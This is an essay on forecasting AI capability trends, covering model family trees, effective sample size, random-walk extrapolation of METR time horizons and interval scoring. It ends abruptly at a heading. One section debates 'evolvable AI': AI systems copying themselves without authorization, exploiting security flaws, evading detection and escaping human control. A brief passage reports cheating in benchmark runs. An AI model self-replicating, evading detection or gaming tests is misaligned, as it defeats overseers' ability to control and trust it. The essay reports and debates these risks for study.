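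Among child models, 23% had a different task label from their parent, and 95% of those changes fitted a single order, from low-level tasks such as filling in a missing word, through translation and text generation, to classification. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that this order mirrors the stages of building a machine-learning system. A simpler explanation is that developers turn general models into specialized ones and seldom do the reverse. Languages fit this explanation too, since base models tend to list many languages and their derivatives one or a few, usually including English. Documentation also gets shorter, with a parent's model card about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated".

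### Predictions for a new snapshot

If these directions persist, derivatives uploaded after the 2025 snapshot should have looser licenses, fewer listed languages and shorter model cards than their parents. These traits don't measure capability, since a model whose label lists only English may still write good French. The data omit closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and any derivative whose developer didn't record its parent. They also count Qwen1.5 models of different sizes as separate families, because Alibaba released each as its own base model.

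To test the license prediction, a researcher would keep the 2025 order fixed and look only at children uploaded since then. A forecaster could predict that at least 75% of license changes in a snapshot taken on 1 July 2027 will follow the old order, and count anything below 65% as a failure. About 50% would now follow it by chance, because nobody has fitted the order to the new data.

Comparison with chance is too weak a test, though. Suppose that a tenth of developers ignore the parent's license and choose afresh, and that 80% of those pick MIT and 20% pick Llama. If 900 children have Llama parents and 100 have MIT parents, 72 children will switch from Llama to MIT and only two will switch back. The flow looks strongly directed, even though no developer is reacting to the parent's license. With more licenses, this rule still produces a consistent order among them.

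The two explanations predict different results when the mix of parents changes. If 100 children have Llama parents and 900 have MIT parents, the same rule gives eight switches from Llama to MIT and 18 from MIT to Llama. A fixed pressure toward looser licenses predicts that most changes will still go toward MIT. The best test in a new snapshot would therefore be the pairs of licenses whose shares among parent models have shifted most since 2025.

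### Why sixty models can count as seven

Family resemblance is also a problem for capability regressions, which relate a measure of what models can do, such as a test score, to a predictor such as training computation or release date. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) fitted such relationships to about 100 public models and found that families differ in how efficiently they turn training computation into capability. If an efficient family's models all score above the fitted line for this shared reason, ordinary regression wrongly counts each of them as separate evidence.

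Models from the same family also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models, drawn from 349 on Hugging Face, gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. In a second dataset, two closely related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

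The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones. For n models in equal families of m, with correlation ρ within each family and none between families, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 60 models fall into six families of ten, and scores within each family have a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 60 / 8.2, or about 7.3. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average is 3.7 points. Treating the models as independent would give 1.3 points.

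Adding more derivatives to each family barely increases the effective sample size. With 50 models in each family instead of ten, the sample has 300 models, equivalent to about 7.5 independent ones. Adding four more families of ten to the original sample would instead make it equivalent to 12.2. A forecaster with limited time should therefore look for another family before adding another fine-tuned Llama.

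The general formula for effective sample size is 1ᵀR⁻¹1, where R is the table of correlations between all pairs and 1 is a column of ones. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2015) takes this formula from Cécile Ané, who noticed that the result can be much smaller than the number of species. It was 6 for one family tree of 49 mammal species. But the formula measures only information about an average. Bartoszek proposes another measure, which adds up the part of each species' variation that the others can't predict. This measure gives about 14 for the 60 models.

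Relatedness helps when the predictor varies within families, as model size often does. Comparing a large Llama with a small one cancels whatever the two share, so at a correlation of 0.8, only a fifth of the variance remains as noise in the comparison. The figure of seven applies to averages and to comparisons between families, such as whether models from one country score higher than models from another.

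Even seven may be too high, because the calculation assumes that separate families are independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites earlier findings that models from different providers share wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. A correlation of 0.2 between families would cut the effective sample size in the example from 7.3 to 3.3. Tieman and Markou also compared 38 models by how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten families of tests, though the association was modest, averaging −0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1.

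The 38 models in the study form 703 pairs, but these pairs aren't independent. Each model appears in 37 of them, so one odd model can distort many results. Tieman and Markou therefore calculated the uncertainty for each test by repeatedly resampling models instead of pairs.

Test tasks can be related too. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes weighting each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 100 similar tasks then has ten times the weight of a single unrelated task, rather than the hundred times it would have under equal weighting. This is a rule of thumb and isn't based on an estimate of how strongly the tasks are correlated.

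### Regression with a family tree

Phylogenetic regression replaces such rules with a correction based on the tree. It estimates the coefficients β as

β = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y

where y lists the scores and X holds the predictors, with a column of ones for the intercept. V holds the expected covariance between the errors of each pair of models. *Predicting nutrient content of ray-finned fishes using phylogenetic information* applies this formula to fish species, which face the same problem because close relatives have similar bodies.

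V comes from the tree. In the simplest version, called Brownian motion, a trait drifts at random along every branch, so the covariance between two models is proportional to the length of the path from the root to the point where their lines split. If no two models share any path and all have the same variance, the formula reduces to ordinary regression.

In an example with three models and no predictor, models A and B are siblings with a correlation of 0.8 and both score 70, while C is unrelated and scores 40. The ordinary average is 60. The correction formula gives A and B about 26% of the weight each, so together they count for only slightly more than C, which gets about 47%. This lowers the average to 55.8.

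A trait may follow the tree only loosely, so biologists scale the covariances between relatives by Pagel's λ, a number estimated from the data. As *Fluctuating Environments, Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Flexible Mate Choice* explains, λ = 0 gives ordinary regression and λ = 1 gives the full Brownian correction. If the estimated λ for a measure of AI models were close to zero once the regression included training computation, forecasters could ignore descent for that measure.

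Correcting for relatedness can remove a finding altogether. Languages with more speakers appear to have more speech sounds. *Computational Typology* (2025) reports that this correlation disappears at the level of individual languages once the statistical model includes their family tree, which suggests that shared ancestry or geography produced it. An apparent link between a design feature and high scores among AI models could disappear in the same way if most models with that feature come from one successful family.

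A simpler correction gives each family its own intercept, so its line can sit above or below the others. In a comparison in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), a regression on training computation with family intercepts predicted scores slightly better than the more elaborate method the paper proposes.

But an intercept can't represent a family that also improves faster as its models grow. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that all five parameters of its fitted curves differed dramatically between families. Fitting a separate curve to each family takes more data than researchers usually have, and *Sloth* (2024) quotes a warning that such fits often use only three to five models. Borrowing some parameters from other families helps. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* found that a single training run in a new family was then sometimes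 enough for an accurate prediction.

Family intercepts also treat all members of a family as equally related and different families as unrelated. A tree can represent the partial relationship between Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which share much of a design but no weights. The forecaster must still choose whether the tree follows weights or design, and could fit both to see which predicts the errors better. A tree inferred from outputs, like the one Yax and colleagues built, needs more care. Their distances partly reflect ability, so two models may look related because both are good, and correcting for this apparent relatedness would remove some of the effect the regression is meant to measure.

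### Could AI itself evolve?

So far, people have decided which models to copy and how to change them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026) that this could change. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

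The weaker claim, that people evolve AI designs, is hard to dispute, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) concludes that modern AI already meets the basic conditions for evolution. Some programs automate the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the result. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. Müller and colleagues think such methods are moving toward the ecosystem scenario.

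They argue that imperfect control of AI is dangerous. If people sometimes fail to stop AI systems from copying themselves, the systems that escape are the ones that reproduce, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Breeding might not prevent this. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, contrasts AI with livestock, which became more controllable over thousands of years of breeding. Developers select AI for intelligence, which may make it better at deceiving people. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because a system can pass on what it has learned and design its own improvements. The argument doesn't require superhuman intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any intelligence.

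Boudry accepts the danger of uncontrolled evolution but doubts that AI is close to it. In *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich compare AI development to domestication and argue that AI becomes gravely dangerous if it "goes feral" and reproduces without supervision. He notes that decades of selecting chess programs for ability haven't made them harder to control. Chess programs are a weak comparison because they can't act outside the game, whereas developers now build agents to use computers and the internet. He argues more convincingly that many users selecting models for different purposes are like many breeders, so the selection still isn't blind.

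In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behavior, and that tests of behavior can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and others in which systems exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They concede that this copying "is not yet a consequence of evolution". In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged dogs by behavior and appearance for millennia too. He adds that a deployed model gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because its success at deception doesn't affect how many copies of it will exist.

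Evidence is still missing that inherited differences affect how many copies a variant leaves. Lewontin's conditions for evolution require this, so neither copying nor deception alone meets them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) states the same requirement mathematically. It shows that, under stated assumptions about heredity, variation and selection, competition between models favors those that preserve the distinctions their tasks require. Dalla Riva tests the theory on small models that he could inspect completely, so his experiments don't show that commercial AI meets its assumptions.

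Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, code or other features persist from one copy to the next.
- Something introduces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
- Rewards, market performance, evasion or another pressure favors some variants.
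- It has access to an outside environment, such as a browser or cloud computers.

Many ordinary agents probably already have several of these properties. The list would be more useful for forecasting if it specified how much of each is enough, for example how many generations a system must survive without human help.

If the stronger claim held, capability forecasts would become less reliable for predicting which systems spread. Developers copy models with good scores, but a self-copying program could spread because it is small or hard to detect, and the time between its generations would depend on how fast it copied itself instead of on companies' release schedules. Adoption forecasts would need a different ceiling, since the number of running copies would depend on the computers they could reach as well as on how many people wanted them. Predictions that makers will settle on one design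 would also become less reliable, because defenders would keep changing which variants survive. Forecasts of chip prices would change much less.

Investigators can test the claim at a small scale by comparing copies of a self-copying agent recovered before and after hosting companies introduce a new way to detect it. Under the ecosystem scenario, later generations should evade detection more often than their ancestors did, because of inherited changes that no person chose. The null model is that an attacker rewrote the program, as people who write computer viruses do. Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, merges and other changes, which would help to distinguish between these explanations. Those records would stop when the agent escaped, so investigators would have to infer the rest of the family tree from the copies they recovered.

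## Extrapolating a capability trend and stating its error

Even a regression that accounts for relatedness among models describes only models already built. To estimate what next year's best model will do, forecasters usually extend a trend. They then need to know how large the errors in such forecasts tend to be, and the best evidence comes from older technologies with decades of recorded prices.

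### Moore's law as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the general form of Moore's law on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Without any noise, the law makes the cost after t years

pₜ = p₀e^(μt)

where p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. For transistors μ was −0.50, a fall of about 39% a year. For American milk it was −0.02.

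Real costs wander, and the forecast depends on how they wander. Suppose a shortage makes a product 20% dearer than its trend. Someone who has fitted a straight line to the logarithms expects the price to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift and n is a random shock with standard deviation K, the volatility. The next forecast starts from the higher price because a random walk does not return to a trend line. Béla Nagy and colleagues fitted straight lines to a similar collection in 2013. Farmer and Lafond report that short-term forecasts from those lines were less accurate on average than forecasts from the random walk.

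Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Laser diodes had a drift of −0.36 and a volatility of 0.29, while DNA sequencing had −0.84 and 0.83. Across the 53 technologies, a linear fit on the rate of improvement explains 87% of the variation in volatility. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship beforehand. AI improves faster than any technology in their dataset, so the relationship suggests that forecasts of AI will have large errors.

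### How the error grows

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to get an estimated drift, multiplies it by τ and adds the result to the latest value. The error has two parts:

error = τ(μ − estimated μ) + the sum of τ future shocks

Each future shock has variance K², so together they contribute K²τ. The estimated drift is an average of m past changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies that variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two parts add up:

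variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first part comes from future random shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimated rate. The two are equal when τ = m, and when τ is larger, most of the error comes from the estimated rate.

With K = 0.3, roughly the value for laser diodes, and m = 5, the variance at two years is 0.09 × 2.8 = 0.252. Its square root is 0.50, and e^0.50 is about 1.65. A forecast cost of $100 therefore has a one-standard-deviation range of about $61 to $165. The table gives the factor by which to multiply and divide the forecast.

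| Years ahead | One standard deviation, m = 5 | One standard deviation, m = 20 | 95% interval, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 14 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 96 |

The last column is so wide partly because K is itself an estimate, and five changes are too few to estimate volatility well. Farmer and Lafond therefore use Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. With m = 5, a 95% interval extends 2.78 estimated standard deviations each way instead of 1.96, and the average squared error, in units of the estimated volatility, doubles.

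Shocks can also persist, so one bad year makes the next one worse. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by adding a fraction θ of last year's shock to this year's. If θ = 0.5, the five-year factor in the example rises from 2.6 to about 3.3. They found good evidence of such persistence, so the simple formula somewhat understates the error.

### Hindcasting fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with hindcasts. For each technology, they estimated the drift and volatility from six consecutive yearly costs (five changes), then forecast the cost for every later year in the record. They moved the window forward a year at a time and repeated this, producing 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

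A threefold forecast error would be alarming for the price of milk but not for the cost of DNA sequencing, which is more volatile. To make errors comparable, Farmer and Lafond divided each one by the technology's estimated volatility and by the square root of τ + τ²/m, where τ is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. If the model is right, the rescaled errors should follow the same distribution for every technology and horizon. They approximately did once Farmer and Lafond allowed for persistent shocks.

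The eight thousand forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. A record of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, so the longest records contribute disproportionately many. The 79 years of American milk prices account for 2,701, a third of the total, and for a fifth of those looking no more than 20 years ahead. Forecasts from neighboring years also share most of their data. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by simulating many artificial collections with the same record lengths and comparing the real errors with the simulated ones. The basic results also held when they left out parts of the data.

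Lafond, Bailey and colleagues applied the same procedure to 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), but predicted cost from cumulative production. Their forecasts were about as accurate as those based on time alone. However, their hindcasts assumed that the forecaster knew future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

In practice, this lets forecasters attach odds to a trend, which a line drawn through a chart does not provide. Farmer and Lafond, for instance, estimated only about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

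### Two measures of AI capability

METR's time horizon is the AI capability series that forecasters extrapolate most often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs. This length indicates the task's difficulty rather than the time the AI takes. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

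METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks, six times per task, and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted to the results. The chance is one-half where the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). If α = 7 and β = 1, with time in minutes, the horizon is 128 minutes. The agent then has an 88% chance on a 32-minute task and a 12% chance on one of eight and a half hours.

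GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

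The main alternative to time horizons is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one scale by jointly estimating how hard the tests are and how able the models are, so it can still track progress when a single benchmark runs out of hard questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A forecaster can apply the random walk directly to the index's points, without taking logarithms, and state the error in points. But a score of 174 has no meaning outside the scale, whereas readers can picture a work week, so the worked example below uses time horizons.

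### Hindcasts from 2024 and 2025

Companies release AI models at irregular dates, so there are no yearly changes to average. The formula still works if a change over d years has mean μd and variance K²d, with m now the length of the record in years. If the record covers two years, testing more models from that period improves the estimate of K but leaves m at 2. The estimate of the drift μ depends only on the first and last values and the time between them, so extra models improve it only by averaging out measurement error.

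METR has changed its tasks over time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* allows a cleaner test because it gives ten dated horizons for a single set of unusual machine-learning problems. The horizons rise from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The table shows what the random walk would have predicted for February 2026 from two earlier dates, using only the models released by each date.

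| Date of forecast | Horizon then | Doubling time so far | Forecast | 80% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 6.2 hours | 3.8 months | 139 hours | 5 to 4,100 hours | 37.7 hours |
| June 2025 | 11.8 hours | 4.9 months | 36 hours | 10 to 135 hours | 37.7 hours |

The second forecast is almost exactly right, but that was luck, because its interval spans a factor of 14. The first is too high by a factor of 3.7. OpenAI had just released o1-preview, whose horizon was more than three times the previous record, and estimating drift from endpoints includes such a jump in the normal rate. Both outcomes fell inside their intervals, but an interval from 5 to 4,100 hours would have been no use to anyone planning for 2026.

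These hindcasts are also easier than real forecasting, because a forecaster in 2024 did not have these measurements. A more realistic test uses rates published at the time. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave three doubling times for METR's series: 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer history. Extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon of 2.3 hours at these rates gives 4.0, 3.5 and 3.3 hours for 24 November 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that day, and *AI Doubling Rate* lists its horizon as 4.8 hours. The fastest rate came closest, but if K is near 0.7, even the slowest rate's error was within about one standard deviation for a 109-day forecast.

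Extrapolating the trend predicted better here than some causal arguments did. ryan_greenblatt recalled that it had been reasonable to expect an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was less than a third of that.

### A forecast for November 2027

A forecast from METR's latest figures needs four inputs:

- The starting value is 40 hours, a work week, on 20 November 2026.
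- The drift is 2.31 a year in log units, from a doubling time of 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by about ten.
- K is 0.7, from the nine changes in the WeirdML series.
- The record behind the drift is three and a half years long, roughly the time since GPT-4.

The variance one year ahead is 0.49 × (1 + 1/3.5) = 0.63, and the standard deviation is 0.79. Because K is estimated from nine changes, an 80% interval extends 1.4 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of three. The longest 50% horizon METR has published for a public model by 20 November 2027 is therefore forecast to be about 400 hours, or ten work weeks, with an 80% interval of 130 to 1,200 hours. The forecast will count as a failure if the actual figure is outside that range.

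The borrowed volatility is the weakest input. Extending Farmer and Lafond's two fitted relationships between speed and volatility to a drift of 2.31 gives a K of 0.9 or 1.8, depending on the curve. Neither value is very reliable so far outside their data, but even the lower one would widen the interval to roughly 100 to 1,700 hours.

Even the narrower interval is a weak test of the current rate. In METR's early 2026 analysis, horizons doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period since 2019. A return to that pace would give 145 hours, which is inside the interval. An outcome of 300 hours would therefore rule out a standstill but would be little evidence of whether the recent faster rate had lasted. The walk also assumes constant drift, which EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives one reason to question.

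### When the tests run out

Costs can fall for decades and still be measured on the same scale, but an AI benchmark stops measuring progress once models solve nearly all of it. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to one-half, so estimating it requires tasks that the model fails. By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

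Small choices of method matter more for recent models. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. Cheating is another problem on long tasks. In a review of tasks longer than eight hours, described in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes.

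The natural remedy is to add harder tasks, but this also changes the scores of existing models. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task set in January, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, even though the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from 4.6 times a year to 6.9 times. The new estimate is within the old one's uncertainty range of 129 to 211 days, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a forecaster who had relied on 165 days without the range would have been badly misled about the growth rate.

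It is also expensive to time people on long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set had times measured on people, and METR estimated the rest. Scores on Epoch's index are uncertain too. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) changed how Epoch calculates the index to get better-justified uncertainty estimates, and forecasters should not mix scores from before and after such a change.

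Predicting a ratio best protects the 2027 forecast against changes to METR's tasks. If METR adds tasks again and retests GPT-6 Astra on them, the forecast is that the new record will be ten times GPT-6 Astra's retested horizon, with an interval from 3.3 to 30 times. If METR adds tasks without retesting GPT-6 Astra, nobody can score the forecast fairly.

### A frontier made of record-holders

In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg plots the frontier of METR's series as a running maximum over 26 models, so only models that beat every earlier one move the line. A random-walk forecast can include values below the current record, even though a record can't fall. In the June 2025 hindcast, the lower end of the interval was 10 hours, although the record was already 11.8 hours. The forecaster should cut the interval off at the current record.

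Record values also tend to be measurements that came out too high by luck. Suppose ten models have the same true horizon and each measurement has an error of 0.3 in log units. The highest of the ten readings will typically be about 60% too high. With only two models, it would be about 18% too high. If the number of tested models grows over the years, some of the apparent progress comes from taking the highest of more readings.

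Missing models cause the opposite error. In mid-2026, METR's page listed no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR says readers shouldn't treat its reports as a complete record of the most capable models. A company may also keep its best model private. A jump in the series can therefore reflect a change in what METR tested, or a delayed release, rather than a sudden advance.

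### No equivalent of dollars per watt

Even Farmer and Lafond's collection includes products without a constant unit, such as television sets. The problem is worse for AI because the unit itself is a statistical estimate.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's.

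This affects estimates of the drift, because GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and its successors' horizons passed through most of the easy stretch as they rose to half an hour. A forecaster who estimates the drift from that period may overestimate later growth. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth was exponential, and horizons kept growing well past 30 minutes.

The level of METR's time horizon series is less certain than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's calculation to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift all horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Similarly, WeirdML's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about three times METR's, but its doubling time of 4.8 months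 is close to METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months). One possible bias remains untested. If METR found stronger professionals for the harder tasks, the doubling time itself would be wrong.

Critics object more broadly that the series doesn't measure useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of Epoch's index fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

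METR would accept much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A constant 33-fold gap would leave the trend intact but delay it by about 18 months, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to real work even if the benchmark forecast is accurate. Four months is too short to tell, just as 109 days was too short to distinguish the three doubling times.

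### Scoring an interval afterwards

The simplest check is whether the outcome fell inside the interval. One result shows very little, since an 80% interval should miss one time in five and a forecaster can always hit by making the interval enormous. If the 80% intervals are right, about 16 of 20 independent forecasts should hit, and the chance of 12 or fewer hits is only about 3%. But 20 hindcasts from one AI series are far from independent, because they share most of their models.

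A fairer score also charges for width. For an interval from l to u that should miss a share a of the time, statisticians use

score = (u − l) + (2/a) × the distance by which the outcome falls outside

and lower scores are better. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the limits they actually believe. With quantities that grow exponentially, it makes sense to measure the distances in logarithms.

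One published forecast can soon be scored. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts a January 2026 forecast that put the longest METR horizon at the end of the year at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. That is a 60% interval, so a is 0.4 and each unit of distance outside the interval adds five to the score. Its width is log(40/15) = 0.98. If the final figure is 40 hours, about where the record stood in November, the score is 0.98. If it is 60 hours, the miss adds 5 × log(60/40) = 2.03, for a total of 3.01. A wider interval of 10 to 100 hours would score 2.30 in either case, worse than Cotra's in the first and better in the second.

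By early March, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative. A record at the 80th percentile is still consistent with the forecast, though. The long-run trend alone had implied somewhat less than 20 hours, so Cotra's decision to raise the median above the trend improved the forecast.

Measurement error also complicates the scoring. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers Cotra's entire forecast range. If the final measurement for 2026 is that uncertain, scoring the forecast against its central value alone gives a false impression of precision. A forecaster can instead draw many possible true values from the measurement's distribution, score the forecast against each, and average the scores. It would be better still to agree on this method before the result is known.

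### Do the survivors flatter the method?

Running hindcasts on a technology requires decades of price records. People tend to keep such records for products that go on selling, which are often the ones that kept getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond say availability was their main criterion for choosing data. They also began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. They applied that test to the full records, which no forecaster would have had at the start.

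Luck can't explain the trends that remain. If none of the 66 technologies had a real trend, about seven would pass a test at the 10% level, but 53 passed, most by a wide margin. The filter also didn't necessarily make the method look better. The method might have forecast nuclear costs well, because they rose by about 14% a year over the period and a random walk can drift upward as easily as downward. By contrast, expert forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

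The objection is stronger for technologies that never entered the database. When a product fails, its price series stops, and the hindcast can't count the forecasts that would have gone wrong afterwards. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors do include several abrupt changes of trend, but only in technologies that survived them. They got similar results when they left out some series, but that check can't make up for the series that were never there.

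Selection bias is stronger in AI because benchmarks go out of use quickly. Researchers abandon a test when scores level off near the maximum, and commentators favor charts with a smooth curve. Forecasters who chose METR's series in 2026 had already seen its seven years of regular growth. They can limit this bias by naming several series in advance and reporting all the results, including those from benchmarks that researchers later abandon.

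Forecasters can also give some weight to the trend ending. A crude guide is that 13 of 66 technologies, about 20%, never had a clear trend, though this doesn't measure how often established trends stop. Giving a 20% chance to a standstill near the present record of 40 hours would raise the probability of a 2027 record below 130 hours from 10% to 28%. It would also lower the bottom of the 80% interval to 40 hours.

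## Deciding whether time or accumulated effort drives progress

The forecast for November 2027 assumes that time horizons grow at the same rate every year, regardless of how much effort AI companies put in. If progress depends on accumulated effort instead, the forecast should change whenever companies increase or reduce their effort. Researchers have mostly studied this question in manufactured products. The general form of Moore's law treats a product's cost as a function of time, while Wright's law treats it as a function of cumulative production.

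As an equation, Wright's law is

c = c₁Z^(−b)

where c is the cost of a unit, Z is cumulative production, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b is the strength of the effect. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a 20% fall per doubling means that b is about 0.32.

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that Wright's law implies Moore's law when cumulative production Z grows at a steady rate r. After t years, Z has grown by a factor of e^(rt), so the cost has changed by a factor of e^(−brt), which is Moore's law with a yearly drift μ of −br. Both laws then fit equally well, and even with perfect records of cost and production, we couldn't tell which is right.

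### Fifty-one products and two explanations

Real production never grows perfectly steadily, so the two laws could give different forecasts. But when Lafond and colleagues hindcast the costs of 51 products, if one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. For solar modules, multiplying the fitted b by the growth of cumulative production gives a yearly fall of 0.1209 in log units, while the cost record alone gives 0.1213. Wright's law did slightly better across the hindcasts, but only when it was given the true future production.

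The similarity comes from adding up production over many years, which smooths out its swings. If yearly output grows at an average rate g, then

variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in output × tanh(g/2)

With g at 10% a year, the variance of yearly growth in cumulative production is only about 5% of the variance of yearly growth in output. In the magnesium data, yearly growth had a standard deviation of 0.63 for output and 0.21 for cumulative production. Adding up output over time smooths out much of the variation that a regression needs to estimate the effect of experience.

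Wright's law can fit a cost decline well even if growing production didn't cause it, as the data for milk illustrate. Milk's cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year, so doubling would take about a century, while its cost measure fell by 2% a year. Wright's law can match those figures only if each doubling cuts the cost by 83%. Lafond and colleagues attribute such large values to the way they estimated production before their records begin. But under this calculation, any improvement in farming over the period would count as an effect of producing more milk, whatever its actual cause.

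### When production slows

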